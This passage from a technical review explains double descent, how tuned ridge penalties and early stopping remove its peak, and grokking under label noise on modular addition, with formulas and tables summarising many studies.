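When features are selected at random, the full model has lower error than every smaller one. When the most useful features are added first, the full model has more than five times the error of a model with 14 features. Both columns have the same peak and the same end point, so a second descent does not by itself mean that a bigger model is better. Whether it is better depends on how much signal the extra parameters add.

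### The same peak in deep networks

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for double descent in three kinds of network. They trained five-layer convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and trained transformers to translate text. A ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. The researchers varied the width of each network but not its depth, and trained the image networks for up to 4,000 epochs with Adam or 500,000 steps with SGD. On the image sets, they replaced between 0% and 20% of the labels with wrong ones.

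With label noise, test error peaked at about the width at which the network could just fit its training set. More noise made the peak higher. It also moved the peak to wider networks, because fitting more wrong labels takes more parameters. Without added noise, the ResNets' test error only levelled off near this threshold on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100.

Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity to account for training time and data as well as model size. It is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which they set to 0.1. Training longer or widening the network raises this number. They hypothesised that raising it reduces test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may increase test error when the two are close. They did not formally define "well below" or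 "well above", which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

For least squares, effective complexity is roughly the number of features d. A model can therefore cross the threshold because d grows or because the number of examples n does. With d fixed at 100, increasing n from 50 to 90 raises the error due to noise from 1.02σ² to 10σ². *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) studies this case on its own.

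Networks can behave the same way. When Nakkiran and colleagues increased the translation data from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences, some transformers of intermediate size got worse. More data lowers the test error curve overall, but it also moves the peak towards larger models, so the error of a model near the new peak can rise. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of sizes, and four times as much data brought no improvement.

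The third route is training time. When a large ResNet18 was trained with 20% label noise, its test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that could barely fit its labels, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. The smallest networks never reached the threshold, and their test error kept falling.

Ensembles provide some evidence that high variance causes the networks' peak in test error, as it does in least squares. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNets, each with its own random draw of 15% wrong labels, and found that combining their predictions by vote reduced test error most near the threshold. They also argue that any pattern too complicated for the model can produce the peak, not only label noise. The least-squares example with omitted features and the peak on clean CIFAR-100 both fit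 this argument.

### Tuning the penalty removes the peak

An L2 penalty limits the damage at the threshold. In a direction with singular value s, ordinary least squares turns label noise into a squared weight error of σ²/s², which explodes when s is close to zero. Ridge regression replaces this with

σ²s²/(s² + λ)²

which is never more than σ²/(4λ). The penalty also shrinks the signal, so the best λ balances the two errors.

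Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out this balance for the isotropic model, in which all features are uncorrelated and equally strong. The best penalty is

λ = dσ²/‖β‖²

whatever the number of examples. With this λ, the expected error on noise-free targets is the average of

Σ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ)

where the sum runs over all d directions and sᵢ is zero in directions the data do not cover. Adding a training example cannot lower any of the singular values, so no term can increase. More data therefore never hurts a ridge model with the best λ. With 100 examples, 100 features and equal signal and noise, the best λ is 100 and the error is about 0.62 instead of infinite.

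Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved a similar theorem for model size, using models fitted to a random projection of the inputs. In Belkin and colleagues' example, which selects features at random, the average error also falls steadily when the best λ is used at each size, from 1.00 at 14 features to 0.93 at 38, 0.91 at 42 and 0.66 at 100. The best λ falls too, from 64 at 40 features to 4 at 100, because fewer features are left out to act as noise.

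The theorems do not cover every linear problem. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed one with two features, where one feature always comes with a clean target and the other with a very noisy one. Going from one example to two slightly raises the expected error even with the best λ, because the same penalty applies to both features. Hastie and colleagues studied another setting, in which the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. There, each new feature adds information about those variables, error keeps falling beyond the threshold, and very large models do best with no penalty.

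Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, without added label noise, using a range of weight decay strengths. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked at intermediate widths. The peak largely disappeared when they chose the best strength for each width. No single strength was best at every width.

### Two good penalty strengths

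Test error may have low points at two different values of the penalty strength λ. Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent when they varied the weight decay of a ResNet18 instead of its width. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) studied the effect in more detail in *Regularization-wise double descent*, using a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. As they weakened the penalty, test error fell, rose and fell again. One low point was at a typical weight decay and the other at a much stronger one, and the errors at the two points were similar. On CIFAR-100 without label noise, the convolutional network's test error followed the same pattern, but less distinctly.

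Yilmaz and Heckel explain this with a linear model that has many more examples than features. Suppose feature i has variance vᵢ and true weight θᵢ. It then adds approximately

vᵢθᵢ² (λ/(vᵢ + λ))² + (σ²/n) (vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ))²

to the error. The first term is lost signal and grows with λ, while the second is fitted noise and shrinks. Together they form a U with its lowest point at λ = σ²/(nθᵢ²), so features with different true weights have their low points in different places.

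Take a strong feature with variance 1 and a weak one with variance 0.001. Let each carry the same amount of signal, vᵢθᵢ² = 1, and let σ²/n = 1.

| λ | Strong feature's error | Weak feature's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a weight penalty of λ = 1, the model learns half of the strong feature and almost nothing of the weak one. At λ = 0.03, it fits the noise in the strong feature, but the penalty is still too large for it to learn the weak one. At λ = 0.001, it learns half of the weak feature. Using a penalty of 1 for the strong feature and 0.001 for the weak one lowers the total error to 1.00.

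This does not conflict with the proof that the best ridge penalty removes the peak in test error as model size grows. That proof compares the lowest error at each size, and that error can fall steadily even if the path to it has two dips. The proof also uses isotropic features, which all have the same variance and so cannot produce two dips in this way.

In a two-layer network, Yilmaz and Heckel removed the bump in test error and lowered the best error by penalising the second layer more heavily than the first. In the five-layer network, combining weight decay with early stopping did the same. Neither result follows from the linear theory, because double descent occurred only when training moved the weights too far for a linear approximation to hold.

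### Why wide networks can get worse again

Under heavy label noise, test loss can rise again after the second descent, at large network widths. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) call this the final ascent in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. They saw it in two-layer networks on MNIST and in ResNet34s and vision transformers on CIFAR. A stronger L2 penalty made it more pronounced. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the loss curve had an ordinary double descent at λ = 0.0005 and a final ascent at λ = 0.001.

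Their theory explains this using a two-layer linear network with a fixed random first layer and a second layer trained by ridge regression. The number of examples n is far larger than the number of inputs d, but the noise variance σ² grows in proportion to n/d, so κ = σ²d/n stays fixed. Let λ₀ be the penalty strength relative to n/d. The table gives the error this model predicts for κ = 1, where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

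| Width ÷ inputs | No penalty | λ₀ = 0.2 | λ₀ = 1 | Best λ₀ for each width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

With either fixed penalty, error falls and then rises with width. The stronger penalty produces a deeper dip, which makes the later rise steeper, but its error is lower than the weaker penalty's at every width in the table. The stronger penalty therefore "exacerbates" the ascent mainly by lowering error at intermediate widths.

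Test error rises because λ₀ is kept fixed. Widening the random layer increases the squared singular values of its outputs in proportion to the width, so a fixed penalty has less and less effect. If λ grows with the width, the rise disappears and the widest network performs best. This reconciles the linear result with the finding of Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, who chose λ separately for each size.

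The question remains open for deep networks, because Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues tuned λ for each width but added no label noise, while Xue and colleagues added noise but compared widths at the same λ. Other methods of resisting label noise can also cause the final ascent. Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation, which pulls a network's predictions towards its earlier ones, produced it on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% noise. More data weakened the effect. On MNIST with 60% noise, Xue and colleagues saw the final ascent when they used a twentieth of the training set but not when they used half.

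Randomly removing weights before training can lower test error. Xue and colleagues proved that, in a linear model with a random first and last layer, training only a share α of the middle layer's weights is equivalent to dividing λ₀ by α. Keeping one weight in five turns λ₀ = 0.2 into λ₀ = 1, which lowers the error at the largest width in the table from 0.96 to 0.82. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping all the weights worked best when few labels were wrong, and keeping an intermediate share worked best when many were. The same held for a large convolutional network trained on photographs of cars with real labelling mistakes from the web. On CIFAR-10, removing weights gave a lower test loss than any change in λ, so in deep networks it does more than strengthen the penalty.

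### Fast and slow features

Double descent over training time has a similar explanation to double descent over λ. Gradient descent learns strong features quickly and weak ones slowly, so each feature has its own best stopping time. In 2020 Heckel and Yilmaz showed that test error in linear regression is again a sum of U-shaped curves, one per feature. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.001, total error falls to 1.5 early on, rises to almost 2 as the model fits the noise in the strong feature, and returns to 1.5 after about a thousand times as many steps. Giving the weak feature a larger learning rate makes both curves reach their minimums at the same time, which removes the bump.

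In this version, training longer never beats stopping at the first low point. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) therefore considered slow features that are informative and free of noise. If we remove the noise from the weak feature in the example, error falls to 1.5, rises to 1.98 and ends at 1.0, so training longer gives a lower error than stopping at the first low point.

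Three outcomes are now possible, depending on how much noise the strong feature contains. Let q be the error this noise adds once the model has fitted it completely.

- If q is below about 0.07, error never rises, because the model learns the weak feature faster than it fits the noise.
- If q is between about 0.07 and 1.62, error rises and then falls below its first low point.
- If q is above 1.62, error still falls a second time but ends above the first low point, so early stopping is best.

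Stephenson and Lee found the same two critical noise levels in their own model, which has many features, and looked for them in ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with ten random seeds at each width and noise level. Below 2.5% label noise, no network had a second descent. In the standard-width network, the error was lowest at the end of training at 2.5% to 5% noise. At 10% noise, the first minimum was lower than the second, so stopping early did not increase the error. These levels are not universal, since the final error was lower than the first minimum in some of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs with 10% noise.

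Two further experiments support the explanation based on slow features. When Stephenson and Lee kept only the 100 strongest directions of variation in the training images, the bump disappeared but test error increased, as we would expect if the discarded directions were slow and useful. They also interrupted training at various epochs and replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of their fully trained values. This also removed the bump, and with noisy labels it gave a lower test error than ordinary training. The last layer's slow convergence therefore seems to cause much of the delay.

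The weak point of Stephenson and Lee's theory is its assumption that label noise affects only strong directions. In the cluster example and in Bathula and Joshi's networks, random label errors fell mostly in weak directions. Stephenson and Lee leave open which description fits deep networks.

They also regard the last-layer experiment as a counterexample to the effective complexity hypothesis, since the network passes the threshold without a peak. But the hypothesis is only that error *may* rise near the threshold, so the absence of a peak does not contradict it. The hypothesis does not explain when the peak will appear, while the slow-feature theory at least offers an explanation.

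### Falling test loss with the wrong labels still fitted

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) found in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* that test error can fall a second time during training without the network gradually unlearning the wrong labels it has memorised. They trained dense networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, using Adam with a very small learning rate of 0.00001. They measured the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled training images.

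The seven-layer network went through three phases. Up to about epoch 100, it learned only the correct labels. Between epochs 100 and 7,000, it fitted the wrong ones too and its test loss rose. From then until epoch 100,000, its test loss fell even though it still fitted the wrong labels. This differs from grokking, the late jump in test accuracy that the next section discusses, because the network had partly generalised before it memorised.

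The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels just as well after up to a million epochs, but their test loss did not fall a second time. The five-layer network's test loss levelled off and the three-layer network's rose. Fitting every label is therefore not enough to bring test loss down again. The three networks differ in both width and depth, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network, whose accuracy collapsed and did not recover, was closest in shape to the smallest of the three.

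To see how a network can fit the wrong labels and still improve, Kubo and colleagues compared its internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The average activities became less alike during training, especially in the layers near the output. In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images produced activity similar to that of the correctly labelled images and unlike that of the wrongly labelled ones. Training had apparently separated the wrongly labelled images from the general pattern. But the five-layer network separated them about as well as the seven-layer one and still had no second descent, so separation alone cannot explain the second descent.

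### When the optimiser hides the peak

The height of the peak also depends on how well training minimises the loss. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, trained models with a fixed random first layer on MNIST and found that the peak appeared only if the optimiser reached a low enough training loss. A small or rapidly shrinking learning rate, a large batch or badly scaled features could each remove the peak. When they trained ten times longer, for 10,000 epochs, it came back in every case. Two-layer networks behaved similarly.

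Linear regression explains this. At the threshold, the directions responsible for the peak have singular values close to zero, and gradient descent fits a direction at a rate s². After time t, the noise in that direction contributes

σ²(1 − e^(−ts²))²/s²

to the error, which is at most about 0.41σ²t. The infinite peak in the formula for least squares therefore requires infinitely long training. An optimiser that stops sooner limits the error much as a ridge penalty does, even if nobody intended to regularise the model.

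Liu and Flanigan conclude that double descent is unlikely to cause trouble in practice, because after reaching zero training error their models needed 200 to 400 times more training before the peak in test error reappeared. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly suggests that early stopping may explain why studies of language model performance against model size generally find no peak. However, Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 still had a peak at intermediate widths when each network was stopped at its best epoch.

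## When does weight decay make a network discard wrong labels it has memorised?

In the double-descent experiments, test error could fall a second time while the network kept fitting its wrong labels. Strong weight decay can even make a network drop wrong labels it has already memorised. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn to add.

### Grokking on modular addition

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with hours. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and outputs one of 97 classes, one for each possible answer. Only 97² = 9,409 input pairs exist, so researchers train the network on some and test it on the rest.

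In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks like this. The networks soon fitted their training examples but did badly on the test questions until much later, when test accuracy rose sharply. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) added label noise to the task in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. The task is suitable because researchers know which weights implement its rule, so they can separate the neurons that follow the rule from those that memorise. The paper's standard network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. It was trained on the squared loss for 2,000 full-batch steps of AdamW.

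### What the rule looks like in the weights

The weights of a rule-following neuron form waves. A neuron with frequency k has the input weight cos(2πkm/p + φ) for the first number m and cos(2πkn/p + ψ) for the second number n, where φ and ψ are constants. Squaring the sum of the two produces several terms, including

cos(2πk(m + n)/p + φ + ψ)

which depends only on m + n. The neuron's output weight for the answer q is a third wave, cos(2πkq/p + φ + ψ). The product of the two contains the term

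½ cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p)

This term is ½ at every frequency if q is the right answer, but its sign varies with frequency if q is wrong. Summed over the frequencies 1 to 48 with p = 97, it equals 24 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The remaining terms contain φ or ψ, so they average out over many neurons with different constants.

Random label errors have no such regularity, and the neurons that memorise them do not have periodic weights. Doshi and colleagues tell the two kinds apart with the inverse participation ratio. They split a neuron's weights into frequency components of strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and compute

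Σaⱼ⁴/(Σaⱼ²)²

The ratio is 1 if one component holds all the strength and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 are equally strong. Each neuron's score is the average over its three sets of weights.

### Five outcomes

Doshi and colleagues trained networks on 10% to 90% of the questions, at corruption rates from 0% to 90% and several strengths of weight decay. For each example selected for corruption, they drew a new label uniformly from all 97 answers, so about 1% of these examples kept the right label. They classified each network by its accuracy on correctly labelled test questions and on its noisy training labels.

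| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | What the network has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | Learned the rule and memorised most wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% | Between the two neighbouring phases | Learned the rule and memorised some wrong labels |
| Full inversion | At least 90% | Less than 105% minus the corruption rate | Learned the rule and memorised almost no wrong labels |
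| Memorisation | Below 90% | At least 90% | Memorised the labels without the rule |
| Forgetting or confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Lost the rule after learning it, or never learned it |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. The thresholds work poorly at low corruption rates. With 5% corruption, a network that memorises nothing still matches 95% of its training labels, so it meets the conditions for both coexistence and full inversion.

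Without weight decay, many networks ended in coexistence. Partial inversion also occurred, but only with plenty of training data. Networks with very little data or very noisy labels memorised without learning the rule. Adding weight decay enlarged the region of full inversion and let networks learn the rule from fewer examples.

### What happens at 35% corruption

Doshi and colleagues closely examined one network trained on half of the questions, about 4,700 examples, of which roughly 1,630 had wrong labels.

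| Weight decay, λ | Outcome | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | Full inversion | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Forgetting | Chance | Chance |

With enough weight decay, training has two stages. In the first, the network fits nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also groks the rule. In the second, training accuracy drops suddenly towards 65%, the share of labels that are correct, while test accuracy stays near 100%. The network now gives the true answer for the wrongly labelled examples instead of the label it had memorised.

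On a wrongly labelled example, two of the network's 97 outputs stand out even without weight decay, one for the wrong label and one for the true answer. Without decay, the output for the wrong label is higher. At λ = 5 the two are similar, and at λ = 15 the output for the wrong label is far lower than the output for the true answer.

These values of λ are much larger than usual. With the learning rate η = 0.01 and λ = 15, AdamW removes 15% of every weight at each step. The gradient-based part of the step moves a weight by about η at most, while decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|, so no weight can stay much above 1/λ in magnitude. At λ = 15 that limit is 0.067, slightly above the typical starting weight of 0.05.

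At λ = 20 the network first reached full inversion, but then its weights shrank towards zero and both accuracies fell to chance. Its outputs are products of three weights, so it can collapse like the three-layer networks discussed earlier. Doshi and colleagues saw forgetting only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and they no longer saw it when they replaced the square activations with ReLUs.

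### Which neurons do the memorising

In the coexistence phase, the neurons' scores fell into a high group and a low group. Weight decay moved neurons from the low group to the high one, and under full inversion the low group almost disappeared.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the low-scoring neurons do the memorising by removing neurons one at a time from a network in coexistence. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on test questions and correctly labelled training examples. When they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, test accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the wrong labels. In a network with partial inversion, removing the high-scoring neurons increased the number of wrong labels it reproduced. The memorising neurons were still active in that network, but the high-scoring neurons,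 which compute the rule, had been outweighing them.

Batch normalisation also suppressed wrong labels, without converting the neurons. The layer multiplies each neuron's output by a trainable factor, and training made this factor smaller for low-scoring neurons. The distribution of scores hardly changed, so the network still contained the memorised labels, but they had less influence on its output. Part of the effect came from training on small random batches, which encouraged inversion even without normalisation.

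These results held only partly in other networks. One-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks needed weight decay to reach full inversion, and batch normalisation led only to coexistence in the ReLU networks. With cross-entropy loss, inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay strengths.

### Why a rule can cost less than a list

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to a difference in the size of the weights needed to memorise examples and to implement a general rule. Memorising needs larger weights for each additional example, while the same rule can handle any number of examples without larger weights. Above a critical amount of data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards the rule. The network still memorises first because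 gradient descent learns that solution faster. The account also predicts "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it when training continues on a dataset below the critical size.

Label noise adds a third option, which is to learn the rule and memorise only the wrong labels. Suppose the rule needs a sum of squared weights R, each memorised label adds c to this sum, and each unfitted label adds ℓ/n to the average loss over n examples. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the options compare as follows.

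| Solution | Cost of the weights | Cost of unfitted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise every label | (λ/2)cn | 0 |
| Learn the rule and memorise the wrong labels | (λ/2)(R + cρn) | 0 |
| Learn the rule only | (λ/2)R | ρℓ |

The second solution is cheaper than the first if n > R/(c(1 − ρ)). Only correct labels help to pay for the rule, so 35% noise raises the critical amount of data by a factor of 1.5 and 80% noise raises it by a factor of five. The third solution is cheaper than the second if

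λ > 2ℓ/(cn)

The condition for discarding the wrong labels does not depend on the noise rate, because the weight penalty for memorising them and the reduction in training loss from fitting them both grow in proportion to their number. Whether the network discards them therefore depends on the strength of the decay, while whether it learns the rule depends on the amount of correct data.

This count reproduces most of the phases. It also explains why networks with more training data discard wrong labels more easily, since each label makes up a smaller share of the average loss. Partial inversion follows if memorising some labels increases the weight penalty more than memorising others.

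The condition for learning the rule does not contain λ, so the amount of data a network needs should not depend on the strength of decay. Doshi and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their networks needed less data when decay was stronger. But their runs lasted only 2,000 steps, and stronger decay may simply have helped more networks reach the rule in that time. AdamW also does not minimise a sum of squared weights exactly, so the count is only a guide to these experiments.

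Comparing the total loss of the two solutions predicts where training should end, but not which solution appears first. Song and Ye (2026) studied which comes first in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using modular division with correct labels. They timed how long transformers of different sizes took to learn the task and to fit an equally large set of random labels. Small models learned the task faster than they could memorise random labels, and they generalised without delay. Larger models memorised faster, and grokking first appeared near the model size at which the two times were equal.

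### A rule hidden under 80% noise

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. They used cross-entropy loss, with up to 4,097 neurons and 200,000 passes through the data, far more passes than Doshi and colleagues used.

Once a network was wide enough to fit every label, making it wider generally improved test accuracy. Stronger weight decay raised the width at which this improvement began. Extra neurons reduce the weight penalty for memorising each label, so a decay strength that prevents a small network from memorising wrong labels can still allow a large one to memorise them.

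At 80% noise, the wide networks memorised the wrong labels and answered many test questions wrongly. Liu and Lu then removed all but the strongest frequency from each neuron's weights, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorised labels overrode it on many test questions. Filtering could not have created the rule from random weights, because the rule also requires the three waves in each neuron to have matching constants. Liu and Lu found that the constants in the trained networks approximately matched.

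Even at this noise level, the true answer is by far the most common label, at 20% compared with 0.7% for each of the 112 wrong answers.

Removing whole neurons helped much less than removing frequencies. In these ReLU networks, many neurons held part of the rule and part of the memorised noise, whereas Doshi and colleagues found two fairly separate groups of neurons in their network with squared activations. In a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer reduced the memorised fraction from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Filtering by frequency requires knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves.

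Another way to prevent memorising is to build part of the rule into the network. Liu and Lu forced the weights for the two input numbers to be equal, so the network had to give the same answer for a + b and b + a. Random errors usually give these two sums different labels, and the network could not fit both. When Liu and Lu gave each such pair the same wrong label, wide networks memorised the errors again.

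The choice of optimiser affected the speed more than the outcome. Wider networks did better than narrower ones with AdamW, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. Plain gradient descent generalised noticeably in only one of the settings tested and was still improving when training ended. Stronger weight decay clearly sped up grokking under AdamW and Muon, but not under Adam.

Liu and Lu also report that networks fit wrong labels slightly before correct ones, the reverse of the order in the earlier image experiments. This is plausible for modular addition, because the network finds no easy pattern at the start, but their MNIST figures do not support it. After one training step with 5% noise, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network that has memorised nothing and classifies 2.9% of images correctly should match (1 − 0.029)/9 = 10.8%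 of the wrong labels by chance. After two steps, the network matched 6.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 6.0% expected by chance.

### How long the network takes

The delay before grokking depends on how fast decay removes weights that the training data do not control. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved this for ridge regression with more features than examples. The training data change the weights only in the directions that the training inputs span. The random starting weights in all other directions do not affect the training error, but they do affect predictions on new inputs. Only decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The delay is therefore proportional to 1/(ηλ).

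In one example with 100 training points, 1,000 random features, learning rate η = 1 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps. After t steps, what remains of the starting weights adds about 0.9 × e^(−2ηλt) to the test error. This added error takes about 22,500 steps to fall below 0.01.

Their proof assumes correct labels. When the loss is averaged over n examples, the ridge filter becomes s²/(s² + nλ). In this example s² lies between about 0.5 and 1.7, so the model would still fit at least 98% of any label noise in every direction after grokking. Halving the fitted noise even in the weakest direction would require a λ nearly 50 times larger. Decay would then remove the leftover weights in about 500 steps, leaving almost no grokking delay.

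Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, extended the calculation to gradient descent with momentum β, the share of the previous step that each new step keeps. If the penalty is part of the loss, the delay is proportional to

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

Decoupled decay has no factor of 1 − β, so with β = 0.95 it takes 20 times as long. Kim tested the formula on addition modulo 17 with correct labels. In one run, the network fitted its training set after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β, and among the runs that reached 90%, the time taken was almost exactly proportional to the formula. But all the runs used the same starting weights and training set.

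Neither result covers AdamW, but 1/(ηλ) roughly estimates how many steps its weight decay takes to have an effect. The estimate is about seven steps for Doshi and colleagues' network at λ = 15 and 10,000 steps at Liu and Lu's standard settings. Each run lasted many times longer than its estimate, but Liu and Lu's wide networks kept their wrong labels, so a long run cannot make up for weak decay.

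### Learning the rule without decay

Grokking does not require weight decay, and Doshi and colleagues' networks learned the rule without it. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, use a model with labels of ±1 to explain how this can happen. One input feature equals the label times a small number ε, and d others are pure noise. The model multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each noise feature by a single weight.

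The noise features fit much of the training set quickly. The useful feature is so faint that u and v grow slowly, on a timescale of 1/ε, and test accuracy rises only once they have grown. This delayed rise happens without weight decay, but only if there are fewer noise features than examples. Otherwise, the noise features fit every label and leave no error for u and v to correct.

Decay can also prevent grokking. At the end of training, the useful feature's contribution εuv is

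max(1 − λ/(εq), 0)

where q is the share of the labels that the noise features cannot fit, roughly 1 − d/n. This is the soft threshold of an L1 penalty, which appears because the L2 penalty acts on a product of two weights. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, q is about 0.1, and the model ignores the useful feature completely once λ reaches 0.001. If ε is ten times larger, λ can be ten times larger too.

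This model's training labels are all correct, so it shows that a network can find a rule without weight decay, but not that the network would then discard memorised wrong labels. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments without decay, some networks trained on plenty of data left some wrong labels unfitted, but their standard network needed added regularisation to reach full inversion.

### A late collapse

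Without weight decay, good generalisation may not last. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images, with initial weights eight times the usual size. The network fitted its training set within 100,000 steps, and test accuracy peaked after about a million. By ten million steps (two million passes through the data), test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy was still perfect. With a weight decay of 0.01, the drop was much smaller.

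This differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues describe, because here the training set stayed the same. To look for a cause, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and compared its spectrum with that of a random matrix. At the peak, the shuffled matrices looked random. After the collapse, the first layer averaged 7.5 abnormally large eigenvalues without weight decay and two with it. Such outliers indicate that some weights have become extreme or that their average has shifted. They appear together with the collapse, but this does not prove they cause it.

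### From addition to natural data

Modular addition favours learning the rule in ways that natural data may not. A network can compute every answer exactly using a few dozen waves, so the weight penalty on the rule stops growing as the dataset grows. The penalty on a rule for recognising cats has no such limit, because more photographs add new poses, breeds and backgrounds. With natural data, there may therefore be no single critical dataset size, only a gradual change in which patterns are worth learning.

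In modular addition, every correct label follows the same rule, so a network can discard any label that breaks the rule without losing a correct one. In natural data, some labels that break the general pattern are correct, like those of the three unusual images in the ridge example. A weight penalty strong enough to make a network discard wrong labels can make it discard these too.

Doshi and colleagues also tested weight decay on a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, and again found full inversion at some strengths and failure to learn at higher ones. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues and by Andriianov and colleagues, in which tuned L2 decay barely reduced the damage from wrong labels. The range of strengths or the length of training may explain the difference. A direct test would be to train one network on the same noisy images for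 much longer, with decay strengths up to the point where learning fails.

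## Does a deeper network memorise more?

Most of the networks in the modular addition experiments had one or two hidden layers, whereas image classifiers often have dozens. Zhang and colleagues' dense network fitted almost every random label with a single hidden layer, so although classical statistics predicts that extra layers make memorising easier, they can raise the memorised fraction by the end of training only slightly. Depth can still change how much harm the memorised labels do and which part of the network stores them.

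### Adding layers at a fixed width

In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, without adding label noise. They fixed the width of the first stage at 16, 32 or 64 channels. At each width, test loss fell with depth and then rose. The networks reached near-zero training loss, so optimisation did not fail at large depths. By contrast, widening a network that already fits its labels usually lowers test error, although Xue and colleagues found exceptions under heavy label noise.

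With only eight channels, test loss levelled off rather than clearly rising, and even very deep networks did not reach zero training loss. Test loss seems to start rising only once a network can fit every label.

Shortcuts between layers do not cause the rise. Nichani and colleagues also trained plain convolutional networks without shortcuts, and test accuracy again fell beyond a certain depth. As these networks got deeper, their accuracy approached that of a wide dense network and sometimes dropped below it. The extra layers seemed to remove the advantage that convolution normally gives on images.

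A linear version of the network suggests how this happens. At infinite width, training amounts to regression with a similarity function xᵀΘx′ between images x and x′, where the matrix Θ depends on depth. If the network averages its final outputs over the image, Θ initially treats all pixels alike. With zeros padding the image's edges, each layer changes Θ, and at infinite depth only its diagonal remains. The similarity function then compares images pixel by pixel, without using the relations between neighbouring pixels. An intermediate depth combines nearby pixels at a useful scale.

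Nichani and colleagues also proved that if this model fits every label, then whatever its depth, its error from label noise is at least that of least squares with more features than examples. The section on double descent derives this minimum, which is 1.11σ² with 10 examples and 20 features. A badly chosen depth raises the error above it.

### Trading width for depth

In *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*, Mori and Ueda (2022) kept the number of parameters fixed by making deeper networks narrower. With 500 inputs and a million parameters, a dense network can have one hidden layer of 2,000 units, two of 781 or five of 441.

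Mori and Ueda trained networks on two kinds of numerical target. A local target is the product of a few fixed inputs, such as x₃x₇, and a global target is the sum of such products across the whole input. They added random noise to the training targets, trained until the loss was almost zero and measured the error on noise-free targets. Deeper networks did better on local targets and worse on global ones, and changing the amount of noise did not alter this.

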